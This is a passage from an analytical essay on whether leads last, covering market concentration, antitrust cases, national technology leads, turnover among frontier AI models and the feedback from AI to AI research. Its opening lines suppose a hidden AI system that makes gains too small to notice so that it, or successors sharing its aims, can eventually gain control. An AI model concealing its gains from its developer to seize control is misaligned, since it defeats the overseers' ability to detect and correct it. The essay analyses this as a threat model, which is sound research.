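A hidden system that made only gains too small to notice would grow slowly, and its developer might replace it before the gains amounted to much. At 5 per cent a month, it would be about 80 per cent better off after a year. To gain control, it would have to stay in use for much longer, or have successors that shared its aims and could take over its gains.

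## Whether leads in markets and in AI development last

In the United States, the largest firms have taken a growing share of many industries since the 1980s. This happened even though companies mostly gain ground in the open, where competitors can copy what worked and governments can count their sales, which could erode a leader's advantage.

### Superstar firms and markups

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), the economist David Autor and four co-authors used the US Economic Census from 1982 to 2012 to calculate the share of sales that went to the four largest firms in each narrowly defined industry. The average share rose from about 38 to 43 per cent in manufacturing and from about 15 to 30 per cent in retail. It also rose in the other four sectors they studied.

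They think customers can now compare products more easily, so a firm that is slightly cheaper or better wins more of the market than it once did. In terms of the contest function, competition has become more decisive. Concentration rose most in industries where patents and productivity grew fastest, which suggests many of these firms won by being better.

National figures can mislead, however. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and his co-authors found that concentration within local markets had fallen, because a national chain that opens a store in a new town gives people there another place to shop. Mary Amiti and Sebastian Heise found that concentration in American manufacturing was roughly stable once they counted the sales of foreign firms.

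A firm with little competition can also charge more. Its markup is its price divided by marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) that the average price at listed American firms was 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 and 61 per cent above it in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because firms with high markups raised them further and gained sales.

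Company accounts don't show marginal cost, so the three economists inferred it with a formula:

markup = elasticity of output × (sales ÷ spending on variable inputs)

The elasticity here measures how output responds to variable inputs, which a firm can adjust quickly. Suppose a firm spends $100 million making goods, sells them for $188 million and has an elasticity of 0.85. Its markup is 1.6, meaning its price is 60 per cent above marginal cost.

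James Traina objected that a firm also needs marketing and management to sell its goods, and that these have become a larger share of its costs. If the firm in the example spends another $50 million on them, and the elasticity for all these inputs together is 0.95, its markup is only about 1.2. When Traina included such costs, most of the increase in markups since 1980 disappeared.

Steve Bond and his co-authors raised a deeper problem in 2021. Most company accounts record revenue but not units sold, so economists often estimate the elasticity of revenue in place of the elasticity of output. A firm that maximises profit buys a flexible input until the last dollar spent on it brings in one dollar of revenue. The elasticity of revenue then equals the input's share of revenue, so dividing one by the other gives a markup of 1 whatever the true markup is. The evidence that large firms have gained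 sales nationally is therefore firmer than the evidence about how much pricing power this gave them.

### Concentrated markets with changing leaders

The combined market share of the four largest firms can stay the same while the firms themselves change. In the mid-1990s most people browsed the web with Netscape. By about 2003 Microsoft's Internet Explorer had roughly 95 per cent of the market, and since 2012 Google's Chrome has been the most popular browser. The market had three leaders in under twenty years, though it was highly concentrated for almost all of that time.

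Concentration makes coming first more valuable to a firm with a small advantage, because the winner gets most of the sales. But turnover shortens the time a winner has to benefit from its lead. Microsoft's lead in browsers looked secure until people started using better ones and then smartphones, for which Internet Explorer was poorly suited.

### Antitrust as a check

Antitrust law can also weaken a market leader. U.S. law allows a firm to be dominant but forbids it from gaining or keeping that position by unfairly excluding competitors. Courts also worry about discouraging investment. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), which Vincent and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court warned that forcing a monopolist to help its rivals could give both sides less reason to build new networks.

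Antitrust law reduced the lead of the telephone company AT&T. AT&T owned most local telephone lines as well as the main long-distance network, so a rival long-distance company could reach its customers only through AT&T's lines. The Justice Department sued in 1974. In 1984, under a settlement, AT&T gave up its local companies, which then had to connect all long-distance companies on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent that year to under half by the late 1990s. The settlement had taken away the control of local lines that made each further gain easy. The break-up was not permanent, since one of the former local companies bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

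In Microsoft's case, antitrust enforcement came too late to save its competitor Netscape. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away with Windows, which ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers, and restricted how computer makers could promote Netscape. The government sued in May 1998, and by the end of that year Netscape had agreed to sell itself to AOL. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in 2000, but an appeals court cancelled the order in 2001, though it agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. Some people think the case made Microsoft more cautious about using similar tactics against Google, which is plausible but hard to test.

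Antitrust is weakest against small individual gains. American firms must notify the government before large mergers. In 2001 the minimum size for notification rose from $15 million to $50 million. Thomas Wollmann found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers almost stopped, and that mergers between direct competitors in that range became more common. A company could therefore become dominant by buying many small rivals without the government examining any of the purchases.

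### How long national leads lasted

A country's technological lead lasts until others copy or surpass it. Sytsma cites two such leads, Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, which ended in different ways and over very different periods.

Britain tried to keep its textile technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Despite these rules, Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had reproduced Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery in Rhode Island, about twenty years after Arkwright patented it in England.

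Britain's share of world manufacturing kept growing for most of the following century, as the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates show.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% |

Copying a machine was much quicker than building an economy that could use it widely. One reason, according to the historian Robert Allen, is that early British machines saved labour but used a lot of fuel and equipment. They were profitable in Britain, where wages were high and coal was cheap, but often lost money elsewhere. As British engineers made them more efficient, the machines became worth buying in countries with lower wages, so Britain's own improvements helped its rivals catch up.

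The United States shared its semiconductor technology from the start. Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and the lab began licensing it in 1952. One early licensee was the small Tokyo company that became Sony. American firms still led in integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip and were invented in 1958 and 1959. But Japanese firms invested heavily and made memory chips with fewer defects, and by the mid-1980s they sold most of the world's supply. Intel, which had pioneered memory chips, stopped making them in 1985, and Japan overtook the United States in total chip sales the next year.

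The American lead had lasted roughly 25 years, but Japan's lasted less than ten. South Korean companies undercut Japanese ones in memory, while American firms moved into processors and chip design. The United States regained first place in the early 1990s and has had about half of world sales since the late 1990s. But it lost its lead in manufacturing as production moved to Asia, and its share of capacity fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to about 12 per cent in 2020.

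### Turnover at the AI frontier

Leads between AI models have been far shorter. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, another 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

These numbers exaggerate the turnover among companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but the new leading model often came from the company that already led. In a later list of leading models from Epoch AI, eight of the 17 were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models. The other nine moved the lead among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Going by release dates, OpenAI's models led for about four-fifths of the time between the end of February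 2024 and early June 2026.

Some changes of lead may not be real. The index rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024, so seven weeks of progress is about 2 points, which is less than the typical margin of error for a leading model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an earlier edition of the index and is 0.8 points behind it in the later one. The index also covers only models with enough public test results, so a laboratory that kept its best system private could be further ahead than its rank suggests.

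Diffusion is easier to measure with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. When they required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag was six months.

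Later studies have mostly found longer lags, though they test narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute's own comparison of hacking ability. Epoch AI has also compared Chinese and American models.

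| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models, overall index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open models, overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models, hacking (AISI) | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Open models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
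| Chinese models, overall index | since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

Edwards and Emberson warn that their figure may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on. The lag has grown on the overall index and shrunk on AISI's measure of hacking, so followers show no clear sign of catching up or dropping out, and are copying the leaders about as fast as the leaders advance.

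### Spending and computing capacity

The money and hardware behind AI are more concentrated than the rankings suggest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year.

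Owning the most hardware has not guaranteed the best model. At the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity and Meta about a tenth, which was more than OpenAI rented. Yet Google's models had led the index for only about six weeks altogether, and Meta's had never led. Both companies use much of their hardware for other work, such as choosing advertisements and, in Google's case, serving cloud customers.

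The investment may also be reaching a limit. Amazon, Google and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their results. A firm that invests more than it earns can keep compounding its advantage only while lenders and shareholders are willing to fund the investment.

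The leading laboratories have grown even faster than the companies that own the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world total at the end of the year. Two companies that started with 20 per cent and kept quadrupling each year while the world's total tripled would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. This is compounding in the strict sense, but it must end soon afterwards, because companies with nearly all the computing power can grow no faster than the world's supply of chips.

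Revenue pays for much of this growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI's models led the index throughout those months, so Anthropic did not need the top-ranked model to win customers. Epoch AI links the increase to demand for AI that writes software and carries out long tasks. Anthropic's gain fits Sytsma's distinction between leading in technology and leading in how widely people use it.

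More revenue also lets the two companies outbid others for scarce hardware. Epoch AI suspects that they were the main reason the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in early 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a rival laboratory, for up to $15 billion a year.

### Diffusion or joint dominance

Frequent changes of leader could mean that AI technology spreads too quickly for anyone to keep an advantage. If so, newcomers should sometimes take the lead, and the gap between the leader and everyone else should shrink. Frequent changes could also mean that a few companies dominate together, in which case the lead should pass among them while outsiders stay about as far behind as before.

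The evidence so far fits joint dominance better. Between February 2024 and June 2026 no company outside the three took the lead, and every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Outsiders reach the leaders' level several months later. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 157.3 on the index, slightly below the 158.6 of OpenAI's best model in early March. By July the best American model scored 162.5.

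Two and a half years is a short time, however, and a leading group can lose its position. Netscape and Microsoft looked like the only serious competitors in web browsers until others overtook them. Concentrated hardware makes entry harder in AI than it was in browsers, but a cheaper way of training models would make it easier.

Among the leading AI laboratories, a small lead is mostly temporary and lasts until a rival's next release. OpenAI stayed in front for long periods by repeatedly replacing its own models. Membership of the leading group is a more lasting advantage, because it brings in the customers and investment needed to train the next model. A laboratory that falls slightly behind can recover, as Anthropic and Google have both done, but one that falls a year behind may lose its customers and then its funding.

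Laboratories in such a group also depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and Google both competes with Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers. A supplier that feared one laboratory was pulling away could charge it more or refuse to expand its contract. But the supplier would lose a great deal of revenue, so it is unlikely to act while the lead is small.

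Antitrust law works better against a single dominant firm than against a group. American courts generally require evidence that competitors agreed to act together, and rivals that merely watch and imitate one another do not break the law. European law can treat several firms as collectively dominant, but a regulator must show that they act as one, which is difficult when they overtake each other every few months.

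The effect of a four-to-seven-month lag on countries and companies outside the group depends on how they use AI. A business that wants help with its accounts loses little by using an older model, but the delay matters more in security. Developers can't take back an open model once they release it, and AISI points out that the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

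A leader could also use those months to gain something that lasts longer than its technical advantage, such as customers who find it expensive to switch, long contracts for chips, or access to other people's computers. Britain's exporters kept many of their markets for decades after foreigners copied their machines. How much a laboratory could gain in seven weeks depends partly on how much progress can be made in that time, which would change if AI systems began to do most of the research.

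## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is

A laboratory whose AI can do AI research can pull ahead without territory, market power or stolen secrets. Its systems find better ways to train the next systems, which then do the research better. If this feedback is strong enough, a lead of a few weeks could widen by itself. In the RAND simulations, almost every run that reached a 100-fold income gap included the assumption that a technology lead reinforces itself in this way.

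### The strength of a loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Efficiency affects its own growth through two feedback loops. In the first, past discoveries change how hard the next one is to make. In most industries they make it harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. In the second loop, more efficient training produces a more capable AI model, which helps make further discoveries.

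Cunningham and his co-authors calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying the elasticities along it, and then add up the strengths of all the loops. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates even if the developers add no researchers or computers. The total plays the same role as the exponent e in the first section.

Suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.3. In the second loop, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes the model 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 per cent. The second loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the total is 0.7, so each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 19 per cent. If each 1 per cent of capability instead sped up discovery by 0.4 per cent, the total would be 1.1, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 7 per cent.

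### Shortages that weaken the loop

Because the elasticities multiply, a single low one can weaken the whole feedback loop. For instance, if people still have to do part of the work, they become the slowest step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this has already happened at Anthropic, where the AI writes code faster than people can review it.

Choosing and developing new ideas may be harder to automate than writing code. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, the best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. These are early results from a test of a single technique.

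Agents can also run out of easy improvements. METR had them speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared them with human contributors, whose labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed gained. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

Computing power could limit progress too, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone can't cause an explosive acceleration. It's unclear whether experiments need to grow this much, because small ones sometimes predict the results of large ones well. Data could also be a limit, because the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics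 and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but in biology, checking may require slower and more expensive tests.

AI may also improve some parts of training much more than others. Suppose a training run uses half its computing power on one step and half on another, and AI can improve only the second. Even if the second step no longer needed any computing power, the run would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and his co-authors call such a limited gain a growth spurt.

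They add that progress could accelerate in narrow skills, such as making code run faster, without accelerating in the wider range of abilities that the economy uses. A laboratory could then pull far ahead at AI research but gain much less influence over everything else.

### The 15 per cent threshold

To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and his co-authors rewrite it as three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is how fast training efficiency grows relative to research effort. They estimate that both tripled each year, so the return is 1.

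The second number is how much capability improves with efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index from the previous section and estimate that it rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows about 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles.

The third quantity is how much each extra point adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate that it would have to be 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, to pass the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

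They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

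The engineers estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and his co-authors think those estimates were very probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Research also needs more than engineers' time, so making engineers four times as productive speeds up research by less than four times.

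Overall AI progress speeds up by less than researchers do, but estimates of how much less vary widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. A model from the AI Futures Project implies that they would have to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic has suggested that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, or about a 40-fold gain if the observed one was fourfold.

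The threshold is uncertain as well. One estimate is that efficiency across the whole training process grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled and nothing else changed, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18 per cent.

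An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive, and the next eight raised this to four times. The gain per point would have risen from about 5 per cent to 13 per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors think the gain per point is rising, though they don't know how fast. Chan and his co-authors also think that AI systems have not yet reached the threshold, but that newer ones are probably approaching it.

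### Progress if AI did all the research

Cunningham and his co-authors estimated the feedback while people still did much of the work. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that if AI did all of it, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. Training a model from scratch takes months and experiments are expensive, but Eth and Davidson argued that these obstacles could shrink as progress continued, because better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient.

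Chan and his co-authors give a more recent estimate of the same kind. They estimate the returns to research effort, r, which compares the speedup from additional research with the slowdown from new ideas becoming harder to find. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9.

Averaged over the three areas, the estimates imply that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

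These estimates could easily be wrong. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends well below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so researchers may have overestimated r by crediting better software with gains that came from more hardware.

If research were fully automated and doubling efficiency doubled the effective number of researchers, the last two numbers in Cunningham and his co-authors' formula would multiply to 1. Progress would then be exactly at the threshold with their return to research of 1, and above it with an r of 1.2.

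### Delay and rising difficulty

Better AI doesn't speed up research immediately, because a laboratory first has to train, test and deploy the new model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model and describes the feedback with a reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model. The gain has to outweigh σ, the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if R is above 1 and fade if R is below 1.

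Hiring more researchers or buying more computers can speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that the feedback has passed the threshold. A system just past the threshold may also improve so slowly at first that nobody can tell it has passed.

The delay limits how quickly the effects can grow, however much a laboratory spends. Suppose R is 1.5 and each improvement takes six months to lead to better research. The effects can then double at most about once every ten months. If the delay fell to three months, they could double about every five months.

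Rising difficulty can also end an acceleration. In Burtsev's simulations, σ increases as AI approaches the limit of current methods, so R eventually falls below 1 unless researchers discover a new approach. The simulations use invented feedback strengths and an artificial scale on which AGI is halfway to the limit and much more capable AI is at 80 per cent. With no feedback, getting from the first to the second takes 72 years. When R rises only slightly above 1 and soon falls back, it takes about 12 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes less than six months.

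In one simulation, R stays below the threshold of 1 throughout, yet the second milestone arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. A laboratory could therefore gain an important advantage from AI research assistants even if progress never became self-sustaining.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic rates the automation of its research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development was at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at or above AL3, where AI can do large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

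These are shares of work, so they don't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26 per cent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74 per cent of the time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

Anthropic has also set a threshold based on speed, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, likewise reported no sustained doubling of progress.

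METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. On that estimate, the use of AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

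Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR also thought AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, according to the German-language news report *KI macht sich selber besser* from stol.it.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a single change of pace doesn't show that the feedback is self-sustaining. If Anthropic's researchers had gained a lasting but one-off benefit from adopting AI agents, progress would speed up and then hold at the new pace, whereas self-sustaining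 feedback would keep speeding it up. Distinguishing the two will take more than one year of data.

OpenAI measures how often its agents complete research tasks without help. In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam read its figures on real research tasks as flat, which would suggest that gains on public tests were not carrying over into research. Later figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) show a clear rise. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

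Agents' success still depends heavily on the type of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that the agents raise productivity about 1.7-fold, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported.

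CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warned in January 2026 that evidence on this subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. METR's access to Anthropic is an improvement, but it covers only one company. Anthropic's 26 per cent and OpenAI's success rates measure different things, so nobody can compare them.

### Whether the leader keeps the speed-up

Even strong feedback widens a lead only if the leader benefits more than its rivals. Suppose a follower is four months behind on an index that rises by 14 points a year, a gap of about 4.7 points. If the same AI tools double the pace of both laboratories, the gap stays at 4.7 points and the follower is only two months behind. But if the follower relies on copying, and copying still takes four months, it falls 9.3 points behind. The gap stays the same only if copying speeds up as much as research does.

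Burtsev extends the reproduction number to several laboratories that each benefit from their own improvements and from the others'. In an invented example, a discovery gives the leader 10 points and its only rival nothing at first. If feedback is mostly shared, each point of improvement at one laboratory produces 0.7 points there and 0.5 at the other in the next generation. If feedback is mostly private, the figures are 1.15 and 0.05.

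| Generation | Mostly shared: leader | Mostly shared: rival | Mostly private: leader | Mostly private: rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 15.3 | 2.0 |

The combined effect grows by 20 per cent a generation whether the feedback is mostly shared or mostly private. If it is mostly shared, neither laboratory could sustain the growth alone, and the leader's advantage almost disappears. If it is mostly private, the advantage grows from 10 points to about 13. The advantage grows only if the feedback a laboratory gets from its own improvements exceeds the feedback its rival gets from those improvements by more than 1.

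In Burtsev's simulations, much more capable AI arrives about three years after AGI if three laboratories share improvements freely, and about six years after AGI if they keep most improvements to themselves. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not a forecast.

Real laboratories have both kinds of feedback. They sell access to their models, publish some research and lose staff to one another, all of which helps their rivals. They also keep some methods secret and use new models internally before releasing them. METR's evidence included three Anthropic models that were better than any available to the public.

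A laboratory that withholds its best model keeps the research benefit to itself but gives up revenue that could pay for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that revenue forms its own feedback loop, even for a single firm. This loop is mostly private, because a rival that copies a method doesn't receive the customers' money. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power if progress accelerated.

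Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that only 22 points separated the best models of the top four companies in March, on a rating based on people's votes. With that difference, voters would prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth-place model's only about 53 per cent of the time. These ratings cover only public models and the first few months of the acceleration METR measured, so a private advantage could have grown since then. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from catching up, since OpenAI's models led Epoch AI's index for most of the period.

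Nobody has measured what share of its extra speed a leader keeps once others copy it; Sytsma assumed a quarter. Researchers could estimate this share by repeating METR's investigation at several laboratories. If those further behind had sped up as much as Anthropic, the feedback would be largely shared. If only Anthropic had sped up, the leader would be more likely to be keeping most of the benefit.
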